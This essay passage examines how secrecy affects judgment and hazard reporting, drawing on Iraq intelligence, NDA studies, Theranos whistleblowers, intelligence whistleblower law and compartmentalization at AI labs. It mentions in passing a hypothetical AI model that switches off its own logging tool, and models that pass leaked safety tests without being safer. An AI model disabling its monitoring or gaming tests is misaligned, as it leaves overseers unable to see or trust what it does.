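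In a 1982 book also called *Secrets*, the philosopher Sissela Bok argued more generally that secrecy can damage the judgment of those who keep secrets, because it shuts out criticism and feedback and lets them hold on to stereotyped and mistaken beliefs. This requires neither a close-knit group nor a domineering leader. Everyone makes some mistakes that only other people notice, so someone who hears from fewer people will correct fewer of them.

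Bok accepted some secrecy because she thought people need some control over what others know about them and may have good reasons to hide unfinished plans. But she demanded a stronger justification when the people keeping secrets also hold power over others, because outsiders will suffer from mistakes they cannot point out.

### What went wrong over Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. After the invasion in 2003, investigators found no stockpiles and no active nuclear weapons program. The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman in 2005 examined how the agencies had gone wrong.

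The Senate committee blamed a shared assumption that Iraq had active weapons programs, and called the result "group think". Analysts took ambiguous evidence as confirmation and played down evidence against the assumption. The agencies had methods for challenging their own views, such as appointing devil's advocates, but didn't use them. Janis used the term for small, close-knit groups, so applying it to analysts in several large agencies stretches its meaning. Secrecy can't have been the main source of the assumption, because many people without access to the classified evidence also believed it.

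Restrictions on information about sources did more specific damage. Much of the case that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the Robb-Silberman commission found that American defense officials had passed on his reports without properly checking his reliability. Some CIA officers came to doubt him, but their doubts did not reach the policymakers who relied on his claims. The Senate committee also criticized the CIA for withholding details about human sources from analysts who needed them to judge how much weight a report deserved.

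Other failures had little to do with secrecy. After United Nations inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the agencies had no human sources of their own inside the country reporting on its weapons programs. Most of the agencies also wrongly concluded that Iraq wanted a shipment of aluminum tubes for enriching uranium. The Energy Department's experts had access and said in the official estimate that the tubes were poorly suited to that use. The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted their view, but most of the other agencies did not.

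Neither inquiry found that officials had pressured analysts to change their conclusions, although the commission said that the atmosphere did not encourage skepticism. The errors over Iraq are therefore poor evidence that secrecy rules alone produce bad judgment, but better evidence that secrecy about sources can let a bad assumption persist by stopping people from seeing how little supports it.

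### Secret forecasts that proved accurate

Intelligence analysts work in secret, so if secrecy usually ruined judgment, their forecasts would be poor. In the 2014 paper *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence*, David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports with what happened. Their sample included successes as well as failures, so it avoided the main weakness of inquiries that begin after a disaster.

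They measured calibration and discrimination. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give an 80 percent chance happen about 80 percent of the time. They discriminate well if they give higher chances to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster who gives every event the same chance, equal to the average rate at which the events happen, can be perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all, so the forecasts don't help anyone make a decision.

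The Canadian analysts did very well on both measures, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones. The analysts' main error was underconfidence. For example, an underconfident analyst might rate events 80 percent likely when they happen 90 percent of the time. If secrecy had made the analysts trust their information too much, one might expect overconfidence instead.

But the comparison does not isolate the effect of secrecy. No group without access to classified information made the same forecasts, so the analysts might have done as well or better using public sources alone. Their forecasts could also be checked later, and learning the outcomes may have helped them correct errors. An analyst who misjudges a hidden weapons program may not learn of the mistake for years.

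### When closed doors help

The usual argument for closed meetings is that people speak more frankly in them. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that secrecy can improve policy because advisers are more willing to tell leaders unwelcome things in private. An adviser may not ask a clumsy question if they expect the press to report it.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, provided an unusual chance to test this. In 1993 the members of its interest-rate committee learned that staff had kept transcripts of their meetings, and they agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software that sorts text by topic to compare the committee's discussions before and after this change. They expected the release of transcripts to matter most to newer members, who still had reputations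 to build, so they compared those members with more experienced colleagues.

Publication led the newer members to prepare more thoroughly and bring more data to the discussion of the economy, but also to conform more when the discussion turned to policy. On balance the change seemed to help, because the topics they raised had more influence on what others said later. But the study measured how members talked, not whether they set better interest rates.

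Esser's review describes an experiment in which groups played prison administrators dealing with a riot. Experimenters told some participants they would have to answer for the decision. Their groups had more trouble agreeing, shared influence more equally and took fewer risks. A second experiment found similar effects among men but not among women. Having to answer for a decision later may therefore reduce groupthink even if nobody outside the group can hear the discussion.

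Some groups have also judged well in private. Esser cites an analysis of the jury that acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking. The jurors were isolated and under stress, but they worked through the evidence methodically and showed no symptoms of groupthink. Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy's advisers spent nearly a week secretly discussing how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. The group was almost the same, but Kennedy had changed how it worked. However, McCauley adds that the group quickly chose a tough military response and was careful only in deciding which one.

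Janis's recommendations include asking members to discuss the group's plan with trusted colleagues bound by the same security rules, and inviting outside experts to challenge it. He acknowledged that consulting outside groups raises the risk of leaks. His example of the Cuban missile crisis suggests that a group can debate well in private, as long as its leader wants to hear objections.

Private meetings are most useful when people are afraid of an audience outside the room. Privacy did not help Schlesinger, because the people he hesitated to contradict were in the meeting. Kennedy's advisers also could not have learned through frank discussion whether Cubans would join an uprising, since none of them was an expert on Cuban opinion. The CIA could have asked its own independent analysts that question without telling them where or when the exiles would land.

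## How secrecy rules affect the reporting of problems

Even a leader who wants to hear objections needs someone to raise them. Secrecy rules can discourage an employee who notices a hazard from reporting it, or keep the report from reaching anyone who can fix the problem.

### From noticing a problem to fixing it

A report usually has to get through five steps, and secrecy can interfere with each of them.

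| Step | How secrecy can interfere |
|---|---|
| Recognizing the problem | The employee lacks the fact that would show something is wrong |
| Knowing whom one may tell | The rules seem to forbid telling anyone, or don't name a person who may listen |
| Expecting to be heard | The employee can't show the evidence, or assumes that people with more access know better |
| Accepting the risk | Telling the wrong person could cost the employee a job, a clearance or their freedom |
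| Reaching someone with the power to act | The only people with access may be the ones who approved the work |

A failure at any step stops the report, so small risks at each step combine into a large one. Suppose an employee has an 80 percent chance of getting through each of the five steps. The chance of getting through all of them is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. If secrecy lowers the chance at each step to 70 percent, the total falls to about 17 percent. Removing all risk of punishment would guarantee success at only one step, which would raise the original 33 percent to about 41 percent.

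An organization needs only one successful report, though. If five employees know about a problem and each has an independent 33 percent chance of reporting it successfully, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86 percent. If access limits mean that only one of them knows, that chance falls to 33 percent. These figures are invented, and 86 percent is too high if people who work together tend to keep quiet together.

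The second step often fails because the agreement is vague. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, quote a contract from the Weinstein Company, the film studio at the center of the #MeToo scandal. The contract barred an employee from revealing any non-public information about the company's business or its executives' personal and social activities. Read literally, this clause covers a report that an executive assaulted someone.

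Courts may refuse to enforce such broad terms, but few employees want to go to court to find out. *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which employees often obeyed aggressive NDAs because they feared lawsuits, losing severance pay or trouble finding another job. Some people leaving AI labs have also had to decide whether to obey such terms. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people hold back lawful speech because they fear punishment.

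### Silence without secrecy rules

People also keep quiet at work when no rule requires it, so secrecy rules can't explain every unreported problem. For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals and other industries, and 34 said they had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important with a superior.

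Many people gave more than one reason for not speaking up. Twelve feared a label such as "troublemaker", eleven feared damaging a relationship they relied on, and ten thought speaking up would change nothing. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight worried about hurting someone else.

Futility was therefore about as common a reason for not reporting problems as fear of punishment, and a promise not to punish anyone doesn't make reporting seem less futile. Secrecy rules can make both worse. An NDA adds a legal penalty to the social ones. Employees without access to a project can't find out whether anyone acted on earlier reports about it, so they may decide that reporting is useless even if managers fixed every problem.

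Milliken and colleagues suggest that people fear labels such as "troublemaker" because colleagues then trust them less, leave them out of discussions and stop cooperating, and their work suffers. Under a need-to-know rule, a manager can exclude someone by taking them off an access list, and may not have to explain why.

Silence also seems to spread among colleagues. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same issue and were also uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by watching what happened to others. So when five people know about a hazard, the chance that at least one reports it may be much lower than if each decided independently.

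The interviews have limits. The participants were part-time business students at one university, mostly young, who had volunteered for a study about speaking up. They mostly described problems such as an incompetent colleague, a poor procedure or unfair pay, and someone who stays silent about these might still report a dangerous machine. The study also had no comparison group working under strict secrecy. But later research supports the general picture. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up* describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys, including one of healthcare workers, in which feeling powerless played a key role in silence.

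### What happened when three states narrowed NDAs

To find out how much NDAs add to the silence that would exist without them, researchers need a situation in which the agreements weaken and little else changes. Conditions in three American states came close to this in 2019 and 2020.

Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) cover about 57 percent of American workers, according to a survey that Sockin and colleagues used. Coverage ranged from 41 percent in construction to 70 percent in professional, scientific and technical services. Industries with more NDAs also had better average ratings on Glassdoor, a website where people review their employers anonymously. This may be because NDAs silence unhappy workers, but firms with valuable secrets may also be better places to work.

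The three states then stopped employers from using NDAs to hide certain kinds of misconduct, while still letting them protect trade secrets.

| State | In force from | What employers could no longer use NDAs to hide | Covers older agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2019 | Unlawful acts in the workplace | Yes |
| New Jersey | March 2019 | Discrimination, retaliation and harassment | No |
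| Illinois | January 2020 | Alleged unlawful employment practices | No |

Sockin and colleagues combined three comparisons of more than 3.6 million reviews from 2015 to 2021: before and after each law, between states with and without such laws, and between industries with many and few NDAs. A before-and-after comparison alone would not have been enough, because the states passed other workplace laws at about the same time. If the NDA rules mattered, ratings should have fallen most in the three states, after the laws took effect, in industries where NDAs were common.

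Ratings fell more in industries with higher NDA coverage. Each additional 10 percentage points of coverage went with an extra fall of 0.027 stars on a five-star scale. For an industry with 60 percent coverage, Sockin and colleagues calculate a fall of about 0.16 stars, nearly 5 percent of the average rating. This involves some extrapolation, because no industry had coverage near zero. The data directly cover the difference between construction and professional services, which is about 0.08 stars.

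The study later appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* with slightly different figures. According to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), ratings fell by about 6 percent and mentions of harassment rose by 24 percent. Reviewers wrote about 8 percent more under "Cons" but no more under "Pros". In the 2022 version, about 2 percent of reviews mentioned harassment, so a 24 percent rise means roughly one more such review in every 200.

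Reviewers who gave low ratings also became less likely to hide their job titles. This suggests that they were less afraid of being identified, a reasonable fear given that more than 100 employers had sued Glassdoor to find out who wrote reviews. People probably became more willing to describe existing problems, since workplaces are unlikely to have suddenly got worse in just these industries and states.

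But the laws that weakened NDAs also strengthened protection against retaliation, and news coverage of NDAs peaked shortly before the laws took effect. When Sockin and colleagues accounted for that coverage, the fall in ratings shrank by a fifth. Some people may have spoken up because they had learned about their rights. If so, telling employees what they may say has some effect by itself.

The press also seems to have learned more. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* that affected firms got more news coverage after such laws, and that the coverage became more negative in tone.

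### From more speech to more safety

Job seekers can learn from a bad review of an employer, but the review may never reach anyone who can fix a safety problem. Complaints to regulators are closer to safety reports, but the evidence on them is weaker. Sockin and colleagues estimate that sexual harassment complaints to the federal employment commission rose by 26 percent after the laws. Workplace inspections prompted by safety complaints rose by an estimated 43 percent, but that estimate is so imprecise that the true change could be zero. The Covid-19 pandemic also began soon after the laws took effect and gave workers new reasons to complain.

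deHaan and colleagues looked for changes in safety itself. They studied 13 states that limited NDAs between 2018 and 2020 and compared workplaces that belonged to the same firm but lay in different states. After the laws, recorded injuries fell by about 6 percent, and safety and health violations also fell.

This is encouraging, but total hours worked also fell by about 4 percent, and people who work fewer hours have less time to get hurt. If both estimates are right, injuries per hour fell by only about 2.5 percent. Most of the 13 laws mainly concerned sexual harassment, so it isn't clear why they would prevent injuries. deHaan and colleagues suggest that firms improved conditions in general once they could no longer hide bad ones from job seekers. Their paper is an early draft.

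They also cite a less encouraging study by Koenraadt, Raghunandan and Ruchti. In that study, reviews that mentioned safety were followed by fewer inspections prompted by whistleblowers and no improvement in safety measures. Some employees may post a review instead of telling a regulator. If so, freer speech could reduce the number of reports that reach someone with the power to act.

Chen and Ma found that laws weakening NDAs reduced the hiring of women at venture-backed start-ups by about 8 percent, apparently because firms saw a greater legal risk. None of these studies concerns trade secrets, which the laws still let employers protect. A hazard in an AI model may be inseparable from a trade secret, so a law that frees people to discuss harassment would not settle whether an engineer may discuss the hazard.

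### Two junior employees at Theranos

Two junior employees at the blood-testing company Theranos managed to alert people with the power to act on a problem, but it took about a year and a half and they had to go outside the company. Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and ran it with Ramesh Balwani. They promised fast, accurate tests from a drop of blood from a fingertip. According to *United States v. Holmes* (2025), the Ninth Circuit decision that upheld both executives' fraud convictions, Theranos only ever ran 12 kinds of test on its own device, the Edison. It ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of them modified, and hid this from investors.

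Secrecy divided the staff at Theranos from early on. John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the company, writes in *Bad Blood* (2018) that Elizabeth Holmes discouraged the engineers and chemists working on an early device from talking to each other, so the head of engineering could not tell whether a failure came from his own part of the device or from the chemistry. At trial, Holmes defended the secrecy with a reason that many honest companies would also give. Dark Daily quotes her testimony that the company's laboratories were producing a "huge amount of invention" and the company needed to work out how to protect it.

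Erika Cheung, who worked in the laboratory, testified that staff would delete up to two of six data points to get the result they wanted, according to BioSpace's *Elizabeth Holmes Trial*. When she took her concerns to Balwani, he asked what made her think she was qualified to judge. She also testified that he told her to process patients' samples "without question" if she wanted to keep working there, MassDevice reported.

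Cheung's colleague Tyler Shultz wrote to Holmes in April 2014 about serious problems with the testing. He and Cheung also had dinner with his grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. BNN Bloomberg (2021) reported that Cheung told George Shultz the company's claims did not match what was happening inside it. George Shultz sided with Holmes.

Both employees soon left. Shultz had contacted New York regulators under an alias while still at Theranos, and he later spoke to *The Wall Street Journal*. Theranos threatened lawsuits in response, according to Dark Daily. According to the blog Prison Professors, a letter to Cheung bore the address of a friend she had just moved in with, which made her think the company was following her. She still wrote to the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories in 2015, and *The Irish Times* reported that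 her letter triggered a surprise inspection.

The inspectors finished their visit in November 2015. In a letter the following March, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (2016) told Theranos that its laboratory had failed five basic federal requirements, covering blood-cell testing, testing systems, the laboratory director, the technical supervisor and the testing staff. The problems with blood-cell testing put patients' health in "immediate jeopardy". The agency also faulted the laboratory for having no quality-control procedure for the Edison before May 15, 2014, a month after Shultz's email.

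The agency had first sent Theranos its findings in January 2016. Theranos said in a statement that the findings did not reflect the current state of the laboratory and that the most serious one applied only to blood-cell testing. The second claim was accurate. In February, Theranos then submitted a plan to correct the problems, but the agency rejected it as inadequate in its March letter. The Ninth Circuit notes that the inspectors found quality-control failures on both the Edison and the modified commercial machines.

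### Secrecy and fraud at Theranos

The executives knew about the problems despite the secrecy and still failed to act. Several employees testified that they had told Holmes and Balwani about unreliable results as they occurred, and that the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device. Freer discussion among the staff would not have made Balwani listen. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, had as much access as anyone and still left in November 2014. He testified that staying would have called his integrity as a physician into question (Fortune, 2021).

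Secrecy mattered more outside the company. Theranos let important guests at demonstrations believe that the Edison was testing their blood, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on other machines. Carreyrou writes that when a state inspector visited in December 2013, Balwani told staff not to enter or leave the room with the Edisons, and the inspector saw only the laboratory with the commercial machines. Without that secrecy, the fraud would probably have collapsed much sooner.

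The secrecy rules that separated engineers from chemists made the device harder to develop, and they might have done so under honest executives too. But honest executives would have had good reason to act on Shultz's email. The fraud therefore explains why the warnings failed inside Theranos, and secrecy helps explain why they took so long to reach people outside it.

This account depends heavily on testimony from a criminal trial. Holmes's lawyers questioned Rosendorff's competence. According to Fox Business' *Elizabeth Holmes trial*, they also stressed that Cheung was a low-level employee and that the laboratory director was responsible for accurate tests. The jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. The Ninth Circuit amended its opinion in December 2025 and left the convictions in place.

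The case also provides little evidence about how often such reports succeed. It became famous because two people persisted. If every employee at a company obeyed a threatening letter, the company's problems might never become public.

### Lawful routes for intelligence staff

Cheung could legally write to a regulator, but an intelligence officer can send classified evidence only to officials authorized to receive it. The main whistleblower law for federal employees also excludes most intelligence agencies. Congress created a separate way to report "urgent concerns" in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. These concerns include serious violations of law in an intelligence activity and false statements to Congress, but not disagreements about public policy.

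The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, a watchdog inside the government with access to classified information. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, the inspector general passes it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. If the inspector general rejects it, the employee may contact the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for contacting them securely.

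The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 set out whom employees could report problems to. It did much less about the risk of reporting, because it did not forbid agencies to punish people who used it. An agency could end someone's career by revoking their security clearance, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court had ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for such a decision.

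President Obama's Presidential Policy Directive 19, issued in October 2012, banned reprisals against intelligence employees who report through approved channels, including reprisals that affect their security clearances. Someone who loses a case inside their own agency can ask a panel of three inspectors general to review it. The panel can recommend a remedy but can't order one. Congress wrote the main protections into law in 2014 and extended them to contractors in 2018.

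Senior officials can still hold up a complaint. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress after the Justice Department advised that it did not meet the law's definition of an urgent concern. The inspector general then told the congressional committees that the complaint existed, and Congress received it in late September. It reached Congress only because the inspector general persisted and the dispute became public.

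Figures on reprisals are scarce. In 2018, the Daily Beast reported on an unreleased review by the same inspector general's office of 190 cases of alleged reprisal at six agencies. The agencies had found in the employee's favor in one case, which took 742 days.

This does not prove that the other 189 employees were right. People sometimes blame a poor evaluation on an earlier complaint, and reprisal is hard to prove because a manager can nearly always give another reason. But if even one in 20 complaints had been justified, the agencies should have upheld about nine or ten. A record like this can discourage prospective whistleblowers even if they don't know the true rate of reprisal, because it suggests that help would come late or not at all.

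### Thomas Drake

Thomas Drake used the approved routes for reporting problems and still ended up facing prison. In 2001 he became a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. He came to believe that the agency was wasting large sums on a data-analysis program called Trailblazer, had rejected a cheaper system with better privacy protections, and was spying on Americans illegally. He told his superiors, the NSA's inspector general and congressional investigators. He also gave evidence to the Pentagon's inspector general, who was investigating a complaint about Trailblazer from three former NSA employees and a congressional staff member.

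The Pentagon's inspector general finished a report in 2004 that supported some of the criticism, but it was classified, and the public saw only a heavily redacted version years later. The NSA eventually abandoned Trailblazer. Drake, who thought the official routes had failed, began communicating with a reporter at *The Baltimore Sun*. He maintained that he gave her only unclassified information.

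FBI agents searched Drake's home in 2007. In 2010 a grand jury indicted him on ten felony counts, including five under the Espionage Act for keeping national defense information, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. In June 2011, days before the trial, prosecutors dropped all ten counts, and Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer. He had lost his career by the time the judge sentenced him to a year of probation and community service. The judge sharply criticized the government for how long the case had taken.

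Colleagues who watched Drake's case could reasonably have concluded that the approved routes were slow, that their results stayed secret and that using them did not protect a person from later suspicion. Milliken and colleagues found that people learn to keep quiet partly by watching what happens to others. However, prosecutors did not charge Drake for going to an inspector general, and an agency has good reason to investigate an official who talks to a reporter. His case also came before the 2012 directive.

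### The argument for authorized channels

The security case for limiting people to these routes is strong, because an unauthorized disclosure can cause serious and irreversible harm. In November 1975 an Athens newspaper printed the name and address of Richard Welch, the CIA's station chief there. A magazine run by critics of the agency had also identified him. Gunmen killed him outside his home the following month. Nobody has established that the killers relied on either publication, but an agency can't wait for such proof before it forbids these disclosures.

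Compartmentalization strengthens the argument for taking complaints to an inspector general. If it keeps employees from recognizing some hazards, it also keeps them from recognizing some of the harm a disclosure could do. A document that looks like evidence of waste may reveal to a foreign reader which telephone the agency has tapped. An inspector general with wide access can check whether the complaint is right and what its release would expose, and can ask another team for a missing fact, which the employee is not allowed to do.

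The argument holds only if someone on the authorized route is willing and able to act. At Theranos, the company's executives and a board member dismissed the warnings before a federal inspector acted on them. An employee may follow the rules perfectly and achieve nothing if every recipient is inside the organization or has already approved the activity.

Edward Snowden's disclosures illustrate both sides of the dispute. In 2013 Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of classified documents. The documents revealed a program that collected the phone records of millions of Americans, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the program exceeded what the law allowed. But the House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2016 that the vast majority of the documents he took were unrelated to programs affecting individual privacy. He could have exposed the phone program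 without taking most of them.

It is less clear what an authorized complaint about the phone program would have achieved. The intelligence committees already knew about the program, and judges on a secret court had repeatedly approved it. Congress changed it only after the public and judges outside that court learned about it.

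## How AI organisations restrict information among their own staff

Some frontier AI labs have copied the way intelligence agencies divide up secrets among their staff.

### Dividing up secrets at Anthropic and OpenAI

In August 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company restricted which employees knew about its "compute multipliers". This was his term for design changes that make training more efficient, and so have the same effect as extra computing power. Anthropic told employees about a multiplier only if they needed to know about it, so very few people could leak all of these secrets, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this to the practice of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and said Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months.

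Amodei told Patel that a company where 1,000 people all know every secret is sure to have a leaker and a spy. He also said that some secrets amount to a one-line equation, which an employee could memorize. He admitted that Anthropic's security would not stop a government that made stealing the company's model weights its top priority.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates what a lab gains and loses by sharing secrets with fewer people. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of leaking any secret they know. As in the earlier example of the 50 engineers, an employee must know two facts to spot a certain hazard, and the lab chooses at random who learns each fact.

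| Employees who know each secret | Chance that a given secret leaks within a year | Chance that nobody knows both facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0% |
| 100 | 10% | Less than 0.01% |
| 30 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 1% | 90% |

Cutting access from 1,000 people to 100 removes most of the risk of a leak, and about ten people still know both facts. Cutting it from 30 to 10 lowers the risk of a leak by only two percentage points but more than doubles the chance that nobody can see the hazard. The exact figures mean little, but the pattern suggests that the last restrictions a lab imposes do less to prevent leaks than the first ones, and more to hide hazards.

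OpenAI's restrictions seem to have been very tight for a time. Under a policy called "information tenting", employees could get information about a project only if the company had "read them into" it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), a summary of a July 2025 *Financial Times* report. The policy covered o1, a model that OpenAI developed in 2024 under the codename Strawberry. Only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*.

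Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. Such a rule is poorly suited to investigating a hazard, because the investigator may need only one fact about a project. The same person said OpenAI had since begun telling more people the specific things they needed to know.

The reports differ somewhat on why OpenAI did this. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the effort began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security*, OpenAI described the changes as part of a broader investment in security and denied that they were a response to a specific incident. The tent around o1 existed before DeepSeek's release, so the release can't have been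 the original reason for it. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting would have done little to stop this, because anyone who can use the public product can collect its answers without inside information.

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, gave a less severe picture of the company. In *Reflections on OpenAI* (French-Owen, 2025), he called it "a very secretive place" where he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. The company had several Slack messaging workspaces with different permissions, and guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. He regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company announced it to staff.

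But French-Owen also said that senior executives often joined discussions on Slack and that teams formed without asking permission. When his team needed help to launch Codex, a coding tool, it asked the managers of ChatGPT and had two more engineers the next day. Three or four prototypes of Codex circulated before the company chose to launch one. He attributed this duplication to a culture of people starting projects on their own initiative, though secrecy can also cause it.

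His account and the *Financial Times* report may both be right. He worked on a product that the company planned to sell, and staff who trained its most advanced models may have faced much tighter rules. OpenAI also tripled to more than 3,000 people during his year there, so employees could have very different experiences. He left on good terms and called his essay a "little window" into a big place.

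By late 2026, published complaints about OpenAI mostly concerned weak security. Some staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarizes that investigation, says five sources described concerns about access to code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI replied that it keeps sensitive systems protected. The company still enforces its rules on handling information. In October 2026, CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reported that it had parted ways with three researchers over alleged violations.

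A lab can be too strict about conversation and too lax about access, for example by forbidding two engineers to discuss a project in the kitchen while letting hundreds of people download the project's code. If OpenAI did something like this, compartmentalization reduced conversation among its staff without providing much protection. The reports don't establish that it did, or how many of its projects still restrict who can discuss them.

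### Publication rules and unpublished safety research

Labs also restrict what their researchers can tell the rest of the field. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind, which built its reputation partly on publishing, had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former research scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, according to the part of the article that Slashdot reproduced in *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

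Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share work that competitors could exploit or that made Google's Gemini models look bad. DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A commercial motive easily explains keeping useful inventions and Gemini's flaws secret, but it doesn't obviously explain hiding a rival's flaws. Google may have wanted to avoid a public quarrel or judged that describing the flaws would help people exploit them.

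In The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of a European start-up objected that the rules would slow progress in AI. Someone worried about safety might welcome slower progress. A better safety objection is that outside scientists can't check results they never see, and unflattering results about a model are among the most useful for judging its risks. It is unclear from the reports how many of the delayed papers concerned safety, though, and outsiders would learn little about danger from a paper showing that Gemini did worse on a mathematics test.

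By November 2026, DeepMind staff in London had grown frustrated with legally binding limits on their public speech, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that some contracts forbid criticism of the company for life. Google said that it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new hires, but researchers want it to change the old agreements too. Those agreements can still limit what people say, because people often obey clauses that their employer might never enforce.

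Google has also moved its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs department. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports fears that the team will lose access, independence and the ability to detect threats. If the team hears less about new models because it no longer works alongside the people who build them, the move could have the same effect as taking its members off an access list, even without a new secrecy rule.

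French-Owen said that most of OpenAI's safety work was unpublished and that the company should release more of it. He found that more people there worked on safety than critics assumed, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons.

*On closed-door AI safety research* lists both innocent and troubling reasons why AI companies might leave safety research unpublished. Writing a paper takes time, and some findings would help people misuse a model. A published safety test may also end up in later models' training data, and those models could then do well on the test without being safer. More troublingly, a company might hide a safety method because it would be expensive to adopt, or avoid publishing work on catastrophic risks because of the bad press.

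Whatever the reason, one lab may release a model that another lab's unpublished method would have made safer. Researchers may also waste time repeating each other's work, and outsiders have to guess what the labs have already tried. The engineer whose model switches off its own logging tool might be facing a fault that a rival lab found and fixed a year earlier. The rival would lose very little by telling the engineer about the fix if it revealed nothing else about the rival's training methods.

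### How much employees still know

In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the safety research group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders try to estimate how much more lab employees know than the public, despite the reported tents and embargoes. Buck, an outside researcher with many friends at the labs, would be indifferent between working at a frontier lab and owning a crystal ball that reveals what Buck would otherwise learn over the next 2.5 months or so. Lab employees whom Buck asked gave similar answers.

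The essay acknowledges that labs compartmentalize some information, but estimates that being a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outside researcher like Buck and the company's chief executive. If the estimate is right, most researchers at these labs work under much looser rules than the wartime staff of Oak Ridge, who did not know what they were making.

Some of that information matters more for safety than the rest, in Buck and Anders's view:

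- Safety training is the area where employees have the most important advantage. They know which problems come up when a lab trains a model to behave well and how the lab deals with them. Outsiders know very little, for example, about how labs shape a model's character.
- Early knowledge of what models can do matters less. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1 secret for about ten months, but by the time of the essay labs usually released models soon after testing them.
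- Technical inventions have mattered least. Most of what researchers know about the risk of misaligned AI does not depend on the details of a model's design.

Labs have the strongest commercial reasons to protect technical inventions, but outsiders rarely need to know about these to judge safety. This weakens the usual defense of secrecy. If Buck and Anders are right, a lab could tell outsiders much more about its safety training while still protecting many of its most valuable inventions. However, safety training and valuable inventions can overlap, because the same training process can make a model both more capable and better behaved.

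Some employees told Buck that inside information had moderately changed their views on the risk of misalignment, while others said it had made little difference. Employees have also missed important things about their own products. For example, the people who built ChatGPT were surprised by how the public received it.

The essay acknowledges that its estimates are guesses by well-informed people. Buck is also unusually well connected, so an outside scientist without friends at the labs would probably gain more than 2.5 months. An average also reveals little about any one hazard, since an employee might know 60 percent of what the chief executive knows and still lack the one fact that would expose a danger. The estimates cover information useful for making AI go well in general, which is broader than whether an engineer could recognize a fault in a particular model.

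### Why unreleased models raise the stakes

When Buck and Anders wrote, Anthropic was using a model called Mythos internally and did not plan to release it. They expected competition to keep shrinking employees' head start in the near term. But they thought this could reverse if one company's AI systems began to speed up its research, because a company with a secure lead would have less reason to release its best models. Two months of inside knowledge would also be worth more if more progress happened in that time.

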